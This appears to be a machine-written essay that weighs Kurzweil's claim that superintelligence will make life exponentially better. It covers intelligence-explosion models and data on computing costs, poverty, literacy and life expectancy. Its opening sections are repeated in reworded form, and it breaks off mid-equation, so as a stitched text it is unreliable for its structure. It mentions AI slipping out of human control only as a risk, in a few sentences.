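# Whether superintelligence would make life exponentially better

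## The claim and the steps of its argument

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence makes technological change so fast that it transforms human life. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, now a researcher at Google, did much to popularize the idea. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) dates the period to about 2045 and ties it to the larger claim that life has been getting exponentially better because technology has, and that machines more intelligent than people will speed up the improvement. Some critics doubt that such machines will come. Others think they will, but expect that most of the benefits will go to whoever owns them or that nobody will be able to control them.

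Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The usual account of how the world would get from AGI to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, so that their abilities rise far above human level. Some writers call this explosion "the singularity".

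### From Good's machine to Kurzweil's dates

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He began from the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and people would fall far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

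In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) quotes Good's line without the proviso, though he worries about control himself. He separates Good's loop from a second one, which he calls a speed explosion. If computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are programs running on the new hardware, then the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. Chalmers acknowledges that physics would cut the series off somewhere, but he thinks it unlikely that human brains are close to the physical limit, which would leave a good deal of room for machines to surpass us.

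Whether a loop like Good's runs away depends on how hard each further improvement is, which is an empirical question. The philosopher Nick Bostrom models the rate of change of intelligence as design effort divided by the difficulty of the next gain, a formula his critic David Thorstad reproduces in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). If the machines supply the effort, so that it rises in proportion to their intelligence, *I*, and the difficulty stays constant, then d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, which is exponential growth. If instead every gain makes the next one easier, so that difficulty falls as 1/*I*, then d*I*/d*t* = *kI*², and intelligence reaches infinity on a definite date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, has grown a thousandfold shortly before month eighteen, and goes to infinity at month eighteen. But if difficulty rises in proportion to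 *I*, it cancels the growth in effort and progress is linear.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, supplied the name "singularity". The mathematician John von Neumann had already used the word in the 1950s for something he saw approaching, but he seems to have meant ordinary technical progress. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks of computers and their users, closer links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected a great acceleration by analogy with the step from animals to humans. Animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running through "what if" in their heads, and machines would run such simulations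 faster still. Vinge was much gloomier than Kurzweil about what would follow. He thought that Good's machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and he counted human extinction among the possibilities.

In 2005 Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near*, described a time when technical change would transform human life irreversibly, and called it "neither utopian nor dystopian". That description fits poorly with a passage from the same year, which Thorstad quotes, in which Kurzweil expects an end to hunger, poverty and pollution, the reversal of ageing, and eventually a solution to death. In 2024 he stood by his earlier dates for two predictions. He expects an AI to pass a demanding Turing test by 2029, meaning that people will be unable to tell its written conversation from a human's. He has a bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules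 that he calls much harder than the usual ones. By 2045 he expects people to have extended their minds millions of times over by connecting their brains to computers. Kurzweil therefore sees the Singularity as a merger in which AI becomes an extension of the people who use it, whereas Good and Vinge mostly pictured separate machines surpassing people. This partly explains why he worries less than they did about who ends up in charge.

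### "Life Is Getting Exponentially Better"

Kurzweil bases his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he applies it to evolution as a whole, arguing that the best methods from one stage of development are used to create the next, so progress leads to more progress. His 2024 book applies a narrower version to information technology, in which computing gets exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. Kurzweil charts the trend from 1939 to 2023, and argues that it began long before the transistor and will continue after it. He writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, after inflation. That is roughly thirteen and a half doublings in eighteen years, or about 68 per cent growth a year. It amounts to one doubling every sixteen months, which matches the doubling time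 he gives elsewhere in the book.

Chapter 4 of the book, "Life Is Getting Exponentially Better", extends the law beyond the computer industry. In the introduction, Kurzweil promises to show "exponential improvements across a very wide range of metrics that reflect human well-being". According to Daniel S. Smith, who reviewed the book on The Times of Israel's blog platform, Kurzweil supports this with about fifty graphs, including some that show declines in poverty, violence and child labour, and expects AI to accelerate the trends. When people fail to notice this progress, Kurzweil thinks it is largely because disasters make better footage than slow improvement does. David Honigmann's review in The Spectator puts the thesis more modestly, saying that technology makes lives better and more rewarding over the long run of history, which could be true even if the improvement is not exponential.

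Kurzweil predicts that life will change profoundly for the better by 2045 if people can meet the "scientific, ethical, social, and political challenges" of the new technology. If they fail, he writes, "our very survival is in question". Smith quotes him as saying that everyone could have a high standard of living, but that whether society provides it "will be a political decision". He treats the advance of the technology itself as close to settled, and wrote in 2005 that two world wars had not noticeably slowed it. This forecast gets most of the attention, so it is easy to overlook the conditions he attaches to the good outcome.

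Chalmers accepts that an intelligence explosion could make life far better, but he does not forecast that it will. His list of possible benefits is as long as Kurzweil's: "a cure for all known diseases, an end to poverty, extraordinary scientific advances". He also lists the dangers: "an end to the human race, an arms race of warring machines", and the power to destroy the planet. He does not say which list is more likely. He concludes only that even a small chance of an intelligence explosion makes it worth asking how to make the outcome a good one.

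### Three readings of "exponentially better"

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year. So anyone who says that life is getting exponentially better needs to say which quantity they mean, and there are at least three possibilities. On the cost reading, technology gets cheaper and more capable by a steady percentage a year. On the living-conditions reading, things like income, housing, food, safety and health improve at such a rate. On the wellbeing reading, people's wellbeing improves at that rate, meaning how well their lives go for them rather than what they earn or own.

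In the newspaper article *Expect exponential progress*, Kurzweil (2008) moves in a couple of sentences from exponential progress in information technology to falling poverty. He cites the World Bank for the claim that information technology had halved poverty in Asia in a decade, and says that "at current rates" the next decade would cut it by another 90 per cent. But a rate that halves poverty in one decade halves it again in the next. A 90 per cent cut takes more than three halvings, so the forecast requires a large acceleration, not just a continuation of current rates.

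The step from cheap computing to better living conditions is also weak for a more general reason, which is that progress in computing doesn't bring equal progress in everything else. The science writer Sam Kean puts it this way in *We Are the Borg*, his review of the 2024 book in The American Scholar: "There's no Moore's Law for tomatoes". (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) Faster information about farming doesn't remove the weeks a tomato needs on the vine, and a drug that looks perfect in a simulation still needs testing in living bodies. The savings from cheaper computing are limited too. If a family spends a twentieth of its income on computing and computing becomes free, the family can buy about 5 per cent more of everything else, and the price can fall no further. New uses for computing could be worth far more to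 the family than that saving, but somebody has to show that they exist and how much they are worth.

Even if the claim is read as being about cost, there is a gap between what computing costs and what it can do. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. I would be a little careful with this finding.

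## The claim and the steps of its argument

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence makes technological change so fast that it transforms human life. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, now a researcher at Google, did much to popularize the idea. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) dates the period to about 2045. He argues that life has been getting exponentially better because technology has, and that machines more intelligent than people will speed up the improvement. Some critics do not believe such machines will be built. Others do, but expect most of the benefits to go to whoever owns the machines, or expect people to lose control of them.

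Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The usual account of how the world would get from AGI to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, so that their abilities rise far above human level. Some writers call this explosion "the singularity".

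### From Good's machine to Kurzweil's dates

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He began by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. By "ultraintelligent" he meant that it far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and people would fall far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

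The philosopher David Chalmers quotes Good's line without the proviso, though he takes the dangers seriously. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) distinguishes Good's loop from a second one, which he calls a "speed explosion". Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are programs running on the new hardware. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. Chalmers acknowledges that physics would end the series at some point, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be close to the physical limit, which would leave a lot of room to exceed them.

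Whether a loop like Good's leads to runaway growth depends on how hard each further improvement is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expresses the rate of change of intelligence as design effort divided by the difficulty of the next gain, a formula his critic David Thorstad reproduces in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Assuming the machines supply the effort in proportion to their intelligence, *I*, constant difficulty gives d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, which is exponential growth. If every gain makes the next one easier, so that difficulty falls as 1/*I*, then d*I*/d*t* = *kI*², and intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, has grown a thousandfold shortly before month eighteen, and reaches infinity at month eighteen. But if difficulty rises in proportion to *I*, it cancels the growth in effort and progress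 is linear. Which of these cases applies is an empirical question.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea the name "singularity". John von Neumann had used the word earlier, but Vinge thought he meant only normal progress. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks of computers and their users, closer links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected progress to accelerate greatly, by analogy with the step from animals to humans. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, while humans can imagine "what if" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines would run such simulations faster still. Vinge was much gloomier than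 Kurzweil about what would follow. He thought that Good's machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and he counted human extinction among the possible outcomes.

In 2005, Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* described a time when technical change would transform human life irreversibly, and called it "neither utopian nor dystopian". This seems at odds with a passage from the same year, quoted by Thorstad, in which Kurzweil expects an end to hunger, poverty and pollution, the reversal of ageing, and eventually a solution to death. In 2024 he still predicted that by 2029 an AI would pass a demanding Turing test, meaning that people would be unable to tell its written conversation from a human's. He has a bet on this with Mitch Kapor, under rules that he calls much harder than other versions. He also still predicted that by 2045 people would have extended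 their minds millions of times over by connecting their brains to computers. Kurzweil therefore sees the Singularity as a merger of people and machines, whereas Good pictured machines leaving people behind. Kurzweil's view of AI as an extension of the people who use it, which Vinge had also thought the easier route, may help to explain his relative calm about who ends up in charge.

### "Life Is Getting Exponentially Better"

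Kurzweil bases his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he applies it to evolutionary processes as a whole, arguing that the more capable methods from one stage are used to create the next, so progress builds on itself. His 2024 book has a narrower version about information technology, in which computing gets exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. Kurzweil charts the trend from 1939 to 2023, and argues that it began long before the transistor and will continue after it. He writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, after inflation. That is roughly thirteen and a half doublings in eighteen years, or about 68 per cent growth a year, and it matches the sixteen-month doubling time he gives elsewhere in the book.

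Chapter 4, "Life Is Getting Exponentially Better", extends the law beyond the computer industry. In the book's introduction, Kurzweil promises to show "exponential improvements across a very wide range of metrics that reflect human well-being". According to Daniel S. Smith, who reviewed the book on The Times of Israel's blog platform, Kurzweil supports this with about fifty graphs, including some that show declines in poverty, violence and child labour, and expects AI to accelerate the trends. Kurzweil thinks that if people fail to notice the improvement, it is largely because disasters make better footage than slow progress does. David Honigmann, in a review for The Spectator, gives a more modest version of the thesis, that technology makes lives better and more rewarding over the long run of history, which could be true even if the improvement isn't exponential.

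Kurzweil predicts that life will change profoundly for the better by 2045 if people can meet the "scientific, ethical, social, and political challenges" of the new technology. If they fail, he writes, "our very survival is in question". Smith quotes him as saying that everyone could have a high standard of living, but that whether society provides it "will be a political decision". By contrast, he treats the advance of the technology itself as close to settled, and wrote in 2005 that two world wars had not noticeably slowed it.

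Chalmers accepts the potential without making any such forecast. His list of benefits from an intelligence explosion is as generous as Kurzweil's: "a cure for all known diseases, an end to poverty, extraordinary scientific advances". He also lists dangers, including "an end to the human race, an arms race of warring machines", and weapons that could destroy the planet. He does not say which list is more likely. He concludes only that even a small chance of an intelligence explosion makes it worth asking how to influence the outcome for the better.

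### Three readings of "exponentially better"

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year, so anyone who says that life is getting exponentially better needs to say which quantity is growing. The claim has at least three readings. On the cost reading, technology gets cheaper and more capable by a steady percentage each year. On the living-conditions reading, things like income, housing, food, safety and health improve at such a rate. On the wellbeing reading, the steady improvement is in how well people's lives go for them, as distinct from what they earn or own.

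In *Expect exponential progress*, an opinion article for The Christian Science Monitor, Kurzweil (2008) moves within a couple of sentences from exponential progress in information technology to falling poverty. He cites the World Bank for the claim that information technology had halved poverty in Asia in a decade, and says that "at current rates" the next decade would cut it by another 90 per cent. But at the same rate, poverty would only halve again. A 90 per cent cut takes more than three halvings, so the forecast requires a large acceleration, which "current rates" does not imply.

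The step from cheap computing to better living conditions is weak for a more general reason, which is that many other goods don't improve as fast as computing does. In *We Are the Borg*, a review of the 2024 book for The American Scholar, the science writer Sam Kean objects that "There's no Moore's Law for tomatoes". (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) However fast farmers exchange information, tomatoes still need weeks on the vine, and a drug that looks perfect in a simulation still needs testing in living bodies. The savings from cheaper computing are also limited. If a family spent a twentieth of its income on computing and computing became free, its income would buy only about 5 per cent more of everything else. New uses for computing could be worth far more to the family, but anyone making the argument would have to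 show what those uses are and how much they help.

Even on the cost reading, exponential improvement in the cost of computing need not bring exponential improvement in what computers can do. Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In all five, exponential growth in computing power went with only linear gains in performance. At least for the two games, though, whether progress looks linear or exponential can depend on the measure. Their ratings use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, so a steady climb in rating is an exponential climb in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

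That is a problem for the wellbeing reading, because wellbeing has no agreed unit of measurement. On a survey scale from 0 to 10, exponential growth cannot last, since a society that starts at 5 and grows by 2 per cent a year reaches the ceiling in 35 years. An open-ended scale has no ceiling, but wellbeing is still subject to diminishing marginal utility, the principle that each further unit of a good adds less to wellbeing than the one before. Economists often write this as *W* = *a* + *b* ln *C*, where *W* is wellbeing and *C* is the quantity of goods a person consumes. If goods grow exponentially, so that *C* = *C*₀e^(*gt*), then *W* = *a* + *b* ln *C*₀ + *bgt*, which is a straight line. Every doubling of goods adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. The formula is a simplification, and the real curve could bend more or less, but it is enough to show that the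 cost reading could be exactly true while the wellbeing reading is false. Lives may still be going much better, but we can't infer that from the price of computing.

### The premises

To get from superintelligence to better lives for people in general, the argument needs something like the following:

1. The improvement of the past continues.
2. Superintelligence speeds up discovery and production.
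3. Medicine improves, so that people suffer less disease and live longer.
4. More goods and longer lives raise wellbeing.
5. The gains reach most people, in poor countries as well as rich ones.
6. Those who hold power allow this.
7. The AI stays under control.

The appeal to past improvement is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument, because it assumes that the future will resemble the past, and the Singularity is supposed to be the point at which it stops doing so. Vinge called it a point where "our models must be discarded". Kurzweil concedes that nobody can say with confidence what life will be like afterwards. His fifty graphs are therefore better evidence about the years before the Singularity than about the years after it. Extrapolation can go badly wrong even without such a break. In 1960 von Foerster and colleagues published a model of world population in which, as Thorstad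 recalls, continued growth of the same kind would make the population infinite by 2026, but growth slowed.

The premises also differ in how bad it would be if they were wrong. If medicine improves only a little, people get a little less than Kurzweil hopes for, though Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written an essay in which he expects far more improvement than that. If the gains stay with a few owners, those few may live splendidly and the average may even rise, while most people gain nothing. A loss of control could wipe out all the gains at once. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) write in *Intelligence Explosion* that a controlled explosion would benefit humanity enormously, while an uncontrolled one could destroy everything we value. There are also many premises. If, for illustration, each of the seven had a 90 per cent chance of holding given that the ones before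 it hold, the chance that all of them hold would be 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent.

The following sections take the premises in this order and assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence arrives, which Thorstad would not grant. He thinks that ideas for improving AI will get harder to find, and that physical limits and bottlenecks will slow progress. His leading example is Moore's law. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and the doublings continued only because firms kept adding labour and capital. The best reply is that these inputs did grow fast enough to make up for the harder ideas, and AI systems that can do research would be a new input that people could multiply quickly. Thorstad acknowledges that several models on the other side already allow for diminishing returns, and he does not claim that an intelligence explosion is physically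 impossible. His doubts are mainly about how fast and how far machines would climb past human level. A slower climb would make Kurzweil's dates wrong, but it would not settle what the machines would do for people's lives.

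## Whether life has improved exponentially so far

Kurzweil's evidence about the past combines the prices of computing and genome sequencing with social indicators. In a talk reported by AI for Good, a programme of the United Nations' telecommunications agency, he listed the decline of extreme poverty, rising literacy, more spending on education, longer lives, and more homes with electricity and computers. His 2024 book adds democracy and solar power. Most of these have improved enormously over the past century or two. But they haven't all followed the same kind of curve, and forecasts depend heavily on the kind of curve.

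### Costs that fall by a steady percentage

Exponential growth follows the equation d*x*/d*t* = *gx*, where *g* is the growth rate of the quantity *x*. The quantity doubles every (ln 2)/*g* years, and nothing in the equation slows its growth.

Kurzweil's best example is the 11,200-fold rise in computing per dollar since 2005, or 68 per cent a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 per cent more performance each year between 2023 and 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. At that lower rate, computing per dollar would rise about 1,300-fold in 18 years, roughly a ninth of Kurzweil's figure.

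Part of the gap probably comes from what each of them counts. Kurzweil charts the best machine available at each date, while Epoch averages over everything that buyers bought, and most of their money went to Nvidia, whose chips offer less performance per dollar than some of Google's. Epoch's data also cover only three years, in which growth was uneven. Performance per dollar grew about 6 per cent a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as a new generation of chips took over. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) instead counts calculations at 32-bit precision, although AI developers typically train their systems at lower precision, which is faster, and it leaves out the cost of electricity and cooling. The figures in Honigmann's *An AI visionary looks forward to the best of all possible worlds* (2024) imply a 4,000-fold rise in computing per dollar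 since 2005. The figure of 11,200 is therefore less certain than it looks, but growth is exponential and very fast on any of these measures.

Genome sequencing looks similar. Kurzweil says that the cost of sequencing a person's genome has fallen by about 99.997 per cent since 2005, which is equivalent to halving about fifteen times.

In his 2008 newspaper article, Kurzweil used the Human Genome Project to show how people misjudge exponential growth. Halfway through the project's planned fifteen years, researchers had collected only 1 per cent of the genome. But the amount was doubling every year, and seven doublings take 1 per cent past 100, so they finished two years early. The example also shows that this kind of growth has a limit, since the amount collected could not keep doubling once the genome was complete.

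### Shares that run out of room

Literacy is a share of the population, so it can't go above 100 per cent. The standard equation for growth towards a ceiling is the logistic, d*x*/d*t* = *gx*(1 − *x*/*K*), where *K* is the ceiling. While *x* is a small fraction of *K*, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential, at rate *g*. The curve is steepest when *x* reaches half of *K*. Growth then slows towards zero, which gives the curve its S shape. The early part of an S-curve is hard to tell from an exponential.

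According to a mostly favourable review from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, Kurzweil puts literacy at 87 per cent worldwide and 99 per cent in most developed countries. The worldwide rate cannot double, because it would rise by only 13 percentage points even if everybody learned to read.

The same figures fit Kurzweil's view better if we count the people who can't read. If 87 per cent of people can read, then 13 per cent can't, and that share can keep halving, to 6.5 per cent, then 3.25, and so on. The logistic equation predicts that, close to the ceiling, the remaining gap (*K* − *x*) shrinks by a nearly constant percentage a year, set by the same *g* as the early growth. So Kurzweil could fairly say that illiteracy is falling exponentially, if it keeps halving at regular intervals.

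But an exponential fall in a problem brings smaller and smaller gains, unlike an exponential rise in a capability. The first halving of illiteracy would bring reading to another 6.5 per cent of people, the second to 3.25 per cent, and the third to about 1.6 per cent. All the halvings together can add no more than the same 13 points. In computing, each doubling adds more than all the earlier ones combined. Ending illiteracy would be wonderful for the people concerned, but it wouldn't support the idea that life will get better faster and faster.

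Extreme poverty has a floor at zero, so the same reasoning applies. The Cato Institute's reviewer reports Kurzweil's claim that the share of people in extreme poverty halved between 1998 and 2018. The long-run data support him on the direction. The World Bank puts the share at around 60 per cent in 1950 and roughly 10 per cent today. In absolute numbers, World Bank's *Poverty* page gives a fall from about 2.3 billion people in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, while the UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* has 826 million for 2026. (Both use a line of $3.00 a day. The line used to be $2.15, and the World Bank notes that the change affects the level of poverty much more than the trend.)

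The speed of the decline has varied widely, though. The 2.3 billion people in extreme poverty in 1990 were about 43 per cent of the world's population. On these figures, the share fell by less than 1 per cent of its value a year between 1950 and 1990, by nearly 5 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015, and by about 2.4 per cent a year since then. The share would halve every fourteen or fifteen years at the 1990 to 2015 rate, but would take nearly thirty years to halve at the rate since 2015.

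In *Extreme Poverty*, a World Bank data story, Mahler (2026) calls the recent pace of poverty reduction the weakest in decades and adds that more than half of the world's poor live in countries where poverty is rising, often because of conflict and weak governance. In sub-Saharan Africa, extreme poverty rose by two percentage points during the pandemic and returned to its earlier level only in 2025, according to the UN Statistics Division. Further halvings are harder to count on because the countries with most of the remaining poverty are often those where it has stopped falling.

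The floor depends on where the poverty line is. Using a line of $8.30 a day, which suits upper-middle-income countries better, the World Bank's *Poverty & Inequality Update* (2025) counts 3.7 billion poor people. So material improvement could continue long after extreme poverty has ended, with a new S-curve for each higher line. Kurzweil could reasonably point to that, but he would need evidence of how fast people are crossing the higher lines.

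Solar power shows how a forecast can go wrong when a fast-growing quantity is still small. In 2008 Kurzweil wrote that solar generation was doubling every two years and at that rate would meet all the world's energy needs within twenty years. That is ten doublings, or about thousandfold growth. Solar has grown very quickly since, but it is nowhere near on track to supply all the world's energy by 2028. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil predicts that solar will come to dominate the energy supply during the 2030s, according to Nathaniel Rich's New York Times review (2024). He calculated in 2008 that one ten-thousandth of the sunlight reaching the Earth would be enough, so sunlight isn't the constraint. But panels also need land, grid connections and overnight storage, which won't necessarily get cheaper as fast as the panels do.

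Democracy fits neither equation. Honigmann reports Kurzweil's claim that it is becoming more embedded, but objects that this trend reversed in the two years before his review. He cites no index, and two years is a short time. Still, his objection matters because neither equation allows *x* to fall. That assumption is reasonable for literacy, because people who have learned to read rarely forget how, but a country can lose free elections within a few years of gaining them.

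### Life expectancy and the straight line

The best long series on human welfare follows a nearly straight line, not an exponential or an obvious S-curve. *Broken limits to life expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) plots women's life expectancy in the country where they lived longest in each year since 1840. The record rose from a little over 45 years, held by Swedish women, to almost 85, held by Japanese women. It increased by 0.243 years, or nearly three months, per year, and a straight line accounts for 99.2 per cent of the variation. The line for men is almost as straight and slightly less steep, at 0.222 years per year.

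Record life expectancy has risen in a straight line, so its percentage growth has fallen. The annual gain of a quarter of a year was 0.54 per cent of a Swedish woman's life expectancy in 1840, but only 0.29 per cent of a Japanese woman's at the end of the series. If the record had kept growing at its original percentage rate, it would have reached about 107 years by 2000. Kurzweil says that a dollar now buys about 1.6 trillion times as much computing as in the late 1950s, but the growth in life expectancy did not speed up during the four decades of that period that the series covers.

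In Kurzweil's defence, an exponential fall in death rates can produce a merely linear rise in life expectancy. Among adults, the risk of dying in a given year roughly doubles with every eight years of age. So if medicine halves the risk at every age, a woman of 78 faces the risk that a woman of 70 used to face, and adults live about eight years longer. Halving the risk again adds only another eight years. This applies only to adults, since saving small children adds years in a different way. Under the logarithmic formula, exponential growth in goods likewise produces linear gains in wellbeing.

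*Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, a critical reassessment published by the French demographic institute INED, argues that the pace of gains in life expectancy varied as their causes changed. Progress was faster while societies were defeating infectious diseases, and slower more recently, when most of it came from treating and preventing heart disease. The record series also follows whichever country is doing best, which may be far ahead of the others. Oeppen and Vaupel note that the United States was ten years behind the record in 1900, less than one year behind in 1950, and about five years behind in 2000.

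### What caused the improvement

According to the Cato Institute's review, the book claims that the law of accelerating returns has been "directly responsible for nearly every aspect of human life getting progressively better". This is a much stronger claim than saying that computers got cheaper while life got better, and the timing is evidence against it. Kurzweil's chart of programmable computers starts in 1939, and his rough estimates for earlier machines go back only to the 1880s. Oeppen and Vaupel's trend line shows that by 1939, women in the country with the highest life expectancy had already gained about 24 of the 40 years of life expectancy they would gain by the end of the series.

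Oeppen and Vaupel attribute the fall in mortality to a mix of income, healthier surroundings, nutrition, education, sanitation and medicine, in proportions that varied by time and place. Before 1950, most of the gain in life expectancy came from fewer deaths among the young, where clean water, better food and vaccines had much of their effect. After 1950, more of it came from longer survival in old age. A Japanese woman of 65 could expect to live another 13 years in 1950 and another 22 by the time they wrote. Computers presumably contributed to some of this later progress, for example through medical imaging and drug research. But if they had become the main cause, one would expect progress to have accelerated somewhat as they got cheaper.

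Poverty poses a similar problem of timing. Computing got exponentially cheaper throughout the period from 1950 to 2026, while the decline in extreme poverty sped up and then slowed down, so something else must explain the changes of pace. The World Bank attributes the decline to sustained economic growth, particularly in East and South Asia. Luis-Felipe Lopez-Calva, the bank's global director for poverty, says in its 2025 update that countries also need investment in infrastructure, health care, education, skills and institutions. Information technology has surely contributed to growth, and so to the decline in poverty, but that is a much weaker claim than Kurzweil's in 2008 that information technologies had halved poverty in Asia.

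One can agree that the data show improvement without accepting Kurzweil's explanation. Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018) is probably the best-known recent defence of the view that life has improved. Pinker gives much of the credit to scholars, lawmakers who discouraged harmful behaviour, diplomats who discouraged it among nations, and activists who pressed the powerful to repeal repressive measures. He thinks these efforts lasted because people built institutions around them. If he is right, technology doesn't bring social progress on its own. Rich similarly objects to Kurzweil's assurance that "society will adapt" as technology spreads. Societies did adapt to earlier technologies, but often because people organized and fought for the changes.

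Kurzweil could reply that sewers and vaccines are technologies too, and that the broad version of his law covers them. He would be right, and including them makes the link between technology and better lives much more convincing. But it also separates that link from the exponential trend, because the technologies that have most clearly improved life are mostly not the ones whose costs fell fastest. Sewers never got 40 per cent cheaper every year, as computing did on Kurzweil's figures. They still saved a great many lives, because a good sewer system keeps preventing disease for decades after a city builds it.

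The credit for improvements in life is hard to divide exactly because the causes depend on one another. Richer governments can afford sewers and schools, healthier children learn more, and educated adults earn more and pay more tax. Any estimate of the percentage due to information technology would be close to a guess.

### How far the trends can be extrapolated

Long trends have often continued after people explained why they had to stop, which strengthens the case for extrapolating. Kurzweil points out that computing moved from electromechanical machines to vacuum tubes, single transistors, and then integrated circuits. Each technology followed an S-curve, but when it reached its limits, a new one took over and the overall trend continued. He expects the same to happen after silicon.

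Demography offers an even better example. In 1928 the statistician Louis Dublin calculated that life expectancy could never exceed 64.75 years without radical innovations or some fantastic change in human physiology. He didn't know that non-Maori women in New Zealand had reached 65.93 years in 1921. In 1990, Olshansky and colleagues wrote that without major breakthroughs against ageing, life expectancy at 50 should not exceed another 35 years, and Japanese women passed that in 1996. Roser (2020) explains in *The rise of maximum life expectancy*, using an updated version of Oeppen and Vaupel's chart, that populations broke such limits on average within five years of publication. Vaupel told the Los Angeles Times that the rise "has been so linear it's likely to continue". He was extrapolating a straight line, though, so if his forecast holds, it would support steady rather than accelerating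 progress.

The most thorough critic, the science writer Adam Becker, objects in a book chapter, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), that every exponential trend eventually ends and that nothing guarantees a successor technology on schedule. His example is the top speed of a human being. For thousands of years this was the speed of a horse, about 35 miles an hour. Then trains, cars, aeroplanes and rockets each took over from the last, like Kurzweil's stacked S-curves, until the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles an hour in May 1969. When Becker wrote, more than half a century later, no successor technology had arrived and nobody had gone faster.

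Becker thinks computing is going the same way. He quotes Tsu-Jae King Liu, a chip engineer and member of Intel's board, who says that the cost per transistor has risen in the most recent generations. He also notes that carbon nanotubes have not replaced silicon, as Kurzweil had expected them to by about now. Yet Epoch's figures show performance per dollar still growing fast at the end of 2025. This can happen even as transistors become more expensive, because designers can get more useful calculation out of each one. Becker may well be right that the trend will end, but people who have already announced its end were too early.

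Becker is more persuasive when he criticizes how Kurzweil selects milestones. One of Kurzweil's charts shows the milestones of evolution and technology arriving at ever shorter intervals. Becker points out that it omits gunpowder, Newtonian physics, the germ theory of disease and the railway, none of which fits the pattern. He thinks progress appears to accelerate because people remember many recent events and only a few distant ones. Kurzweil answers that he found the same trend in milestones from fifteen different sources. But if people looking back from roughly the same point in history drew up all fifteen lists, the lists could share the same bias. This objection doesn't affect the data on computing costs or mortality, which don't depend on anyone's judgment of what was important.

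The record on poverty shows how badly extrapolation can fail in either direction. In 2026, 10 per cent of people are in extreme poverty. A 1990 forecast that extended the previous forty years' trend at a constant percentage rate would have put the figure at about 32 per cent. The same method applied in 2015 to the previous twenty-five years would have put it below 8 per cent, which is too low by nearly 200 million people.

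## From superintelligence to faster economic growth

Since past trends changed pace so often, anyone who expects superintelligence to make people much richer needs a mechanism as well as a trend. The usual mechanism is a loop in which AI takes over research and production work that now depends on a limited supply of skilled people. More research produces more ideas, which raise productivity, the output that people get from a given amount of labour and equipment. Higher output then pays for more chips and robots, which do still more research and production. The loop is plausible, but people disagree about how strongly each step drives the next and how long the need for human work would still slow some of the steps.

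### How the loops work

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse describe research with an equation that is standard in growth economics:

(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = *cR*^λ / *A*^β

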